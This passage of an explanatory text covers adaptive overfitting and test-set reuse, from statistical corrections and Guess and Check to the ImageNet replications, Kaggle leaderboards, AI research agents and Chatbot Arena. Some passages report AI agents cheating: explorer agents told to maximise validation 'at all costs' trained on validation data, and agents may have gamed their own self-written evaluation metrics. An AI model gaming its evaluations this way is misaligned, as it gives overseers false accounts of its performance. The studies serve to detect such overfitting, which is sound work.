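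Freedman's screening step gives a simple example. If a variable has no real effect, its p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Among variables that pass a 25% screen, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 therefore gives a valid p-value again. A variable with an original p-value of 0.05 has a corrected one of 0.20, and it needs an original p-value of 0.0125 or less to be significant at the 5% level. This correction needs no noise and no fresh data. (Freedman's second regression requires a more complicated calculation, because it estimates the surviving variables together.)

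The calculation depends on the exact rule. If the researcher would have relaxed the screen to 30% after finding too few variables, dividing by 0.25 is wrong. According to Dwork and colleagues, most of these methods are designed for specific procedures and cover a single adaptive step, such as selecting variables and then running a regression. Their framework makes no assumption about the procedure and covers many steps, but its guarantees are weaker.

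### Analysts who forget and analysts who settle

Without knowing the analyst's exact rule for choosing queries or allowing for every possible rule, we can make a general assumption about how strongly earlier answers affect later queries. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) represent the analyst's knowledge as a state h, which is a list of numbers. A rule ψ updates the state after each answer a, and the analyst chooses the next query from the state alone. An analyst whose state never changes is non-adaptive, and one whose state can store everything is fully adaptive.

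**Progressive analysts** gradually forget. For some λ below 1, any two states h and h′ move closer together when the analyst receives the same answer:

‖ψ(h, a) − ψ(h′, a)‖ ≤ λ · ‖h − h′‖

Zrnic and Hardt compare this to recency bias, people's tendency to give more weight to recent evidence. They also give algorithmic examples, such as value iteration, a planning method in which each update shrinks the influence of earlier estimates by a fixed factor.

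Forgetting alone is not enough. Suppose an analyst divides the old state by 1,000 and adds the new answer, rounded down to three decimal places. This satisfies the condition with λ = 0.001, but the state's digits still list every answer so far. Hiding old answers from the analyst doesn't work either. Zrnic and Hardt show that an analyst who sees only the latest query and its answer can encode the whole history in the next query.

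They therefore also assume that the state has limited precision, so that it always lies on a grid with spacing Δ. If the grid has no gaps, a single step would erase the whole memory, because neighbouring states would have to move to within λΔ of each other, and two grid points that close are the same point. A milder version avoids this by keeping the state exact and rounding it only when the analyst chooses a query.

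For example, suppose the analyst halves the old state, adds the latest answer, and uses the result, rounded to three decimal places, to choose the next query. The state never exceeds 2, so resetting it to zero 11 steps ago would change it now by at most 2/2¹¹, which is less than 0.001. The last 11 answers therefore determine the rounded state to within 0.001, which leaves at most three possible values. If the mechanism rounds its answers to whole percentage points, there are 101 possible answers and at most 3 · 101¹¹ possible queries in each round.

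The union bound covers all of these. About 3,600 data points are enough to answer 10,000 queries to within 10 points at 95% confidence, even though every query depends on the one before. If the analyst keeps 90% of the old state instead of half, the memory lasts 88 steps and the requirement rises to about 23,000 points. In general, if K is the number of answers the analyst effectively remembers, the error is of order

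√( K · log(k) / n )

This contains √K, as with exact averages. Added noise doesn't improve it in Zrnic and Hardt's proof, because even the last K queries may depend on the whole history.

**Conservative analysts** respond less and less to new answers over time. Changing the answer in round t changes their state by at most η_t times the size of that change, where η_t shrinks towards zero. The human analogy is anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on early evidence. The main algorithmic example is gradient descent with a decreasing step size, which improves a model by repeatedly querying the data for a direction that reduces the loss and taking a step in that direction.

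Once the step size η_t is too small for any answer to change the rounded state, the rest of the analysis is effectively non-adaptive. With η_t = 1/t and a state rounded to three decimals, this happens after about 1,000 rounds. If it happens after K of the k rounds, differential privacy composes over K steps instead of k, and the error is of order (K·log k)^(1/4)/√n. In the example, with 10,000 rounds in total, the Gaussian mechanism needs about a third as much data, ignoring logarithms.

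Zrnic and Hardt offer these results as an explanation for why gradient descent overfits much less than one would expect from its many adaptive steps. The explanation is incomplete for large models, because each step involves one query per parameter, which multiplies K in both bounds by the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, the bounds guarantee nothing unless the dataset is far larger than a million points. The assumptions are also difficult to check when the analyst is a person, because nobody can measure a person's λ.

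### Guess and check

Rogers and colleagues avoid assumptions about the analyst by testing each answer as it arrives. Their method, Guess and Check, divides the data into a guess set and a holdout set. For each query, any algorithm can use the guess set to propose an answer and a margin of error w, however optimistic. The method then does the following:

1. It computes the query's average on the holdout set, along with a margin m within which this average is reliable.
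2. If the guess is within w − m of the holdout average, it releases the guess and its margin unchanged. The true answer is within m of the holdout average, so it is within w of the guess.
3. Otherwise, it releases the holdout average, rounded coarsely but still accurate to within w.

As in SparseValidate, a union bound over all possible records of the interaction determines m, so the method adds no noise to the holdout averages. For the i-th query after f failures, the permitted failure probability is

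β · c(i−1) · c(f) / ( C(i−1, f) · (1/γ₁) ⋯ (1/γ_f) )

Here β is the total failure probability, C(i−1, f) is the number of ways the f failures could fall among the earlier queries, and γ_j is the rounding step used at the j-th failure. The weights c(j) = 6/(π²(j+1)²) sum to 1, so nobody has to limit the number of queries or failures in advance.

Suppose there are 10,000 holdout points and every guess has a margin of 10 points. With 95% confidence and the simplest version of the check, m at the 10,000th query is 3.4 points if no guess has failed and 4.9 points if two have. About 15 failures would raise it to 10 points, and the method would then have to stop or use wider margins.

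Guess and Check also greatly reduces the data needed for a bound that depends on the number of rounds. Suppose the guesses are averages on an estimation set, and a fresh set replaces it after each failed check. The 10,000 queries in three rounds cause at most two failures, so about 27,000 holdout points and three estimation sets of 4,300 points each are enough. The total of about 40,000 points is less than a hundredth of what EffectiveRounds needs, and neither method needs the start of each round as an input.

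Rogers and colleagues tested Guess and Check with a simulated analyst who asked up to 40,000 queries. Most were random and fixed in advance, but every query whose number was a perfect square combined earlier answers to try to overfit. With guesses from the Gaussian mechanism, Guess and Check certified roughly a hundred times as many answers as the best bounds then proven for that mechanism. With 2,000 or more data points, it also beat two simple baselines, one of which was sample splitting. Reducing the permitted failure probability from 5% to 0.5% made almost no difference.

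With at least 8,000 data points, guesses from Thresholdout allowed nearly a hundred times as many certified answers as Gaussian guesses, although Thresholdout's own theorem gives no useful guarantee at that size. For queries with a true average of 0.9, accounting for their low variance in the check increased the number of certified answers by almost as much.

In another test, with 30,000 data points, the margin for guesses started at 6 points and grew by 40% after each failed check, up to a maximum of 17. Only four checks failed in 40,000 queries, but that was enough to raise the certified margin to the maximum. The certified margin was almost always less than twice the largest actual error so far.

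These results depend on the analyst. Only about 200 of the 40,000 queries were adaptive, and Rogers and colleagues tuned each mechanism's settings to this pattern. An analyst who overfits more often would cause more failures and get wider margins or fewer answers, but the certified answers would still be valid.

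## What happens when real test sets are reused

In the worst case, 1,000 scores on 10,000 test points are enough to inflate a result by ten percentage points. Finding out whether ordinary research causes similar inflation requires scoring existing models on test data their developers never used. The first large studies to do this were in image recognition, where researchers had tuned models on the same two test sets for about ten years.

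### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger pictures in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took new pictures from the original sources, a collection called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and the photo-sharing site Flickr for ImageNet, and used only Flickr pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Two of the researchers did the work of CIFAR-10's student labellers, and online workers checked the ImageNet pictures under the original instructions. The new test sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

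Every model did worse on the new pictures. The table shows some of the oldest and newest.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Growth in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features (before deep learning) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 times |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 times |
| CIFAR-10: best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 times |
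| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 times |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 times |
| ImageNet: best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 times |

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

- **Adaptivity gap:** the original score minus the model's accuracy on the original population. Adaptive overfitting makes this positive.
- **Distribution gap:** the accuracy on the original population minus the accuracy on the population behind the new pictures.
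- **Sampling error:** the accuracy on the new population minus the new score. With 10,000 pictures this is at most about one point at 95% confidence, so it can't explain a drop of 11.

For a single model, nobody can separate the first two parts. But later models had smaller drops than earlier ones. If adaptive overfitting were the cause, their drops should have been larger, because they came out of more years of tuning on the same test set. Each point of improvement on the original test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models' ranking hardly changed. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an early version of the CIFAR-10 experiment, had shown the same pattern. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of ImageNet candidates,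 the models came very close to their original accuracies.

The argument from smaller drops depends on how the drops are measured. A model with 98.4% accuracy makes few errors, and the newest models did worst when measured by growth in error rate. One way to settle this is to assume that the difficulty of pictures follows a normal distribution and that a model gets a picture right if its skill exceeds the picture's difficulty. Its accuracy is then Φ(z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its skill exceeds the average difficulty. If every picture becomes harder by the same amount, every model's z falls by the same amount.

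The published accuracies fit this well. On CIFAR-10, z falls by between 0.42 and 0.48 for all seven models in the paper's main table, with no trend from old to new. On ImageNet, it falls by about 0.32 for the two weakest models and about 0.35 for the others. That difference corresponds to roughly one percentage point of accuracy, so if this account is right, adaptive overfitting on ImageNet grew by at most about one point. Overfitting that affected all models equally would look like a distribution gap, but the earliest models were built before there had been much time for adaptive overfitting.

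### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contest organisers usually split one test set at random into a public part, used for the leaderboard, and a private part, used for the final ranking. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which points are public. Because the split is random, there is no distribution gap, such as one part having systematically harder examples, so the difference between a submission's two scores directly estimates its adaptivity gap.

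In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests that used plain accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two percentage points, and it was negative about as often as positive.

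They also examined the top 10% of submissions separately, because those should be the most adapted to the public data. Two of the largest contests show how far the results are from the worst case:

| Contest | Submissions | Public test points | Gain from a majority vote on coin-toss labels | Difference among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate purchase prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 20 points | Public scores about 1 point too high |
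| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 49 points | Public scores slightly too low |

The comparison with the majority vote favours the entrants, because hundreds of separate teams made these submissions and each saw only its own scores and the leaderboard.

A small amount of overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how likely each public–private difference would be under a purely random split. Large differences were more common than expected. The excess was greatest among the top submissions and smallest among each team's first submission, as adaptive overfitting would produce. But the calculation assumes that every submission had its own random split. Many entrants use the same software and make the same mistakes, so one unlucky split can produce a large difference for all of them.

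Five of the 34 contests had much larger gaps. In one, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. In another, about 4,000 test recordings came from only seven people. A third had just 90 public test points, and the other two had 209 and 100 private test points. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the best submissions.

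Setting aside the small test sets is reasonable, but it also removes the contests in which theory predicts the most overfitting. The study therefore supports only the narrower claim that ordinary competition causes little overfitting to a large test set. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that test sets contain at least about 10,000 examples.

Individual teams can still overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. The curve of its public scores has a sharp peak that is missing from the curve of its private scores. This peak is better evidence of overfitting than the change in rank, because chance alone can move a team several places when many entries have nearly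 equal scores.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the contests with the largest average gaps between public and private leaderboard scores and treats them as a warning about overfitting to public leaderboards. Choosing contests by gap size also selects those with tiny test sets or faulty splits, so these plots can't show how common overfitting is.

### Do similar models or many classes explain it?

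Researchers have proposed several reasons why the damage is so mild. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out that the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all models as if each failed on different samples. If two models nearly always make the same mistakes, a sample that overstates the accuracy of one also overstates the accuracy of the other, so testing the second model adds little risk.

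Among 66 ImageNet models, any two were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. For models with 75.6% accuracy, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the scores of up to 257,397 models, fixed in advance, are all within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Taking the models' similarity into account allows about four times as many. In an automated search for CIFAR-10 models, similarity reached 97.5%, and taking it into account allowed about ten times as many models.

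These gains are smaller than they look. The union bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so a fourfold gain narrows the margin for a fixed number of models by only about 4%. Under the stronger assumption that all models get the easy pictures right and make independent mistakes on the rest, Mania and colleagues' bound allows 10⁸ models. But two exact scores on 50,000 pictures have about 2.5 billion possible combinations, and an adaptive analyst could respond to each with a different third model, which is more models than the bound allows. Mania and colleagues prove a better adaptive bound, provided that a small set of representative models resembles everything the analyst might have submitted. Their measurements can't confirm this condition because they cover only models that people actually built.

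The number of classes matters too. With two classes, an attacker who learns that a random classifier did worse than chance can flip its labels. With 1,000 classes, knowing that a label is wrong leaves 999 alternatives. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m classes and up to about n/m queries, the bias is at most of order

√( k·log(n) / (nm) )

for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the labels. Reaching a given bias therefore takes at least about m times as many queries as with two classes, up to logarithmic factors. Their own efficient attack achieves only √(k/n)/m. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much bias is possible.

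A real attacker knows something about the labels, because good models are freely available. Feldman and colleagues tried three ways of using such a model against ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. The best considered only the model's two most likely labels for each picture, which turns the task into a two-class problem. With 5,000 queries it inflated the score by about 3 points, whereas the majority vote would gain 10 points with as many queries on 50,000 coin-toss labels. The attacker has less to gain on ImageNet because, for many pictures, the model is already right or the correct label is not among its top two.

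This helps to explain why ImageNet has lasted so long as a benchmark, but it can't be the main reason in general. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, takes much less compute to experiment on and has probably been used for more tuning, yet Recht and colleagues found no more adaptive overfitting on it than on ImageNet.

### Testing the analyst

A third explanation is that researchers aren't trying to overfit. They usually look for a better architecture or training method and ignore most of the detail in the scores. This behaviour is easier to study in AI agents than in people, because an experimenter can control exactly what each agent sees.

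In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude eight machine-learning tasks, from predicting incomes to training language models. An "explorer" agent tried up to several hundred models on each task and saw each model's validation score. Its validation scores stayed close to its scores on a hidden holdout set throughout.

The researchers then measured how much information from the validation set the explorer's results depended on. A second agent summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text). A third agent received only this summary and the training data, and tried to reproduce the explorer's result. It succeeded for 38 of 41 successive best models. With an empty summary, it only matched the explorer's first attempt. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply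 at eight, when the summary lost details such as the batch size.

In a separate experiment, explorers learned only whether each model beat the best so far, which is a one-bit version of the Ladder. They did at least as well on the holdout set as explorers who saw full scores, so the agents needed very little information about the validation set to find good models. On the five classification tasks, with up to 50 submissions and seven improvements, the description-length bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points at 95% confidence. The actual gaps were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

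The guarantee for short summaries is much weaker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound for a 32-token summary is about 20 percentage points. The guarantee also covers only the reproduced model, not the explorer's original.

To check that the method could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". Many explorers trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Even with 128-token summaries, the reproducing agents matched none of these 38 results and failed to match 6 of the other 64. So the test detects blatant cheating, but it would probably miss the mild overfitting seen on Kaggle, because a reproduction counted as successful if it came within 5% of the explorer's result, which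 is 4.5 points at 90% accuracy.

### Agents that search for days

Longer searches had seemed to cause more trouble. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studied agents that search through candidate solutions to past Kaggle contests from the MLE-bench benchmark. The agents picked their final entry by validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) reports that picking by test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Performance also got worse when the search ran for longer.

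The 9 to 13 points overstate the overfitting, because picking the best of many test scores is a way of overfitting. If 100 candidates are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest scorer still looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than average.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta suspected that unreliable evaluation was the cause. In earlier systems, each agent wrote its own evaluation code and split the data its own way. Some candidates had lucky splits, and one bug produced perfect scores on any data. In the new system, AIRA2, a separate program scores every candidate on the same hidden search set, and the final entry is chosen using another unseen set. The team tested both arrangements on 30 contests. The table shows the average percentage of human entrants that the agents beat.

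| Who evaluates the candidates | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents, on their own splits | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate program, on a fixed hidden set | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Each figure has a standard error of around four points. With fixed evaluation, the agents kept improving. The gap between their final entry and the candidate with the best test score was about four percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72, so it did not grow as the search continued.

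The two arrangements differ in several ways, so the table alone isn't enough to distinguish lucky splits from bugs or from agents gaming their own metric. Comparing two rules for choosing the final entry is more informative about adaptive reuse. If the agents had overfitted the search set, choosing by search score should have become increasingly worse than choosing by score on the unseen set. The difference stayed marginal, and test performance kept rising under both rules.

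Model similarity helps explain why a fixed set works better. Suppose two models are each right on about 90% of 5,000 validation points, and exactly one of them is right on 4% of the points. If both are scored on the same points, the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points. On separate random splits it is 0.60, because the two scores no longer share sampling errors that cancel in the difference.

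The overestimate from selection alone also grows slowly as a search gets longer. On a fixed validation set of this size, the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would look about 1.4 points better than it is, and the best of 10,000 about 1.6. The overestimate would be smaller if the models were similar. It grows much faster under the majority-vote attack, and none of these agents showed anything like that growth. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

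### Private variants on language-model leaderboards

Some tests of language models reuse very small datasets. The ARC Prize, a contest in solving visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and its organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent systems each had a 50% chance of solving each task, the luckiest would score about 69%. Real systems resemble one another, so the actual effect is probably smaller, but nobody can tell its size from the number of scores.

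Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard run by LMArena, has no fixed test set. Users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private variants of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

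Publishing the best of several scores creates selection bias even if the variants are identical. The team, some of whom work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, entered the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so chance alone could produce the 17-point difference. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

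The size of the bias is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated scores vary, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

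A rough calculation supports the lower figure for identical variants. After n votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best score among 50 identical variants is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, which is 14 points. With 1,000 votes per variant, the average excess would be 25 points.

Variants that really differ can produce a much larger gain, but part of that gain is real. As LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues, a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. Only the part of the score due to luck is an error, and it shrinks as new users vote on the published model. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena therefore plans to mark the score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes, which serve as a fresh test set.

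Fresh votes don't help if developers train on the kind of prompts that Arena users send. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from 0 to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it does, the higher Arena scores would be accurate for Arena users but misleading about the model's usefulness elsewhere.

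### Which causes can each comparison detect?

The studies compare different pairs of scores, so they respond to different problems. The table shows what each problem would do.

| Comparison | Adaptive overfitting | Test data in the training data | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and rebuilt test sets (Recht and colleagues) | Widens the gap, most for newer models | Widens the gap | Widens the gap |
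| Two random parts of one dataset (Roelofs and colleagues; Bertran and colleagues) | Widens the gap | No effect if both parts leaked | No effect |
| Final choice by search set or unseen set (Hambardzumyan and colleagues) | Makes the unseen set the better guide | No effect if all sets leaked | No effect |
| Arena votes before and after release | Lowers the later score | No effect if new prompts resemble the old | Can move the later score either way |

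Leakage of test data into training matters more for language models than it did for the image classifiers of 2019, because developers train language models on large parts of the internet. MLE-bench consists of past Kaggle contests, and people have discussed many such contests online. An agent that had memorised a winning solution would do well on both the validation and test data, so a small gap between the two scores doesn't rule out memorisation.

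Bertran and colleagues recognise this problem. They forbade pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, and they note that the explorers improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model. Very short summaries also failed, which would be surprising if the reproducing agent could already produce the solution without them. They consider the question open and recommend using datasets collected after the language model's training ended.

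A dataset collected later may again contain harder examples, as the new ImageNet pictures did. Recht and colleagues describe a design that avoids both problems. The creators of a benchmark would collect twice as much test data as they need, split it at random and keep one half secret for several years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such secret half for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.
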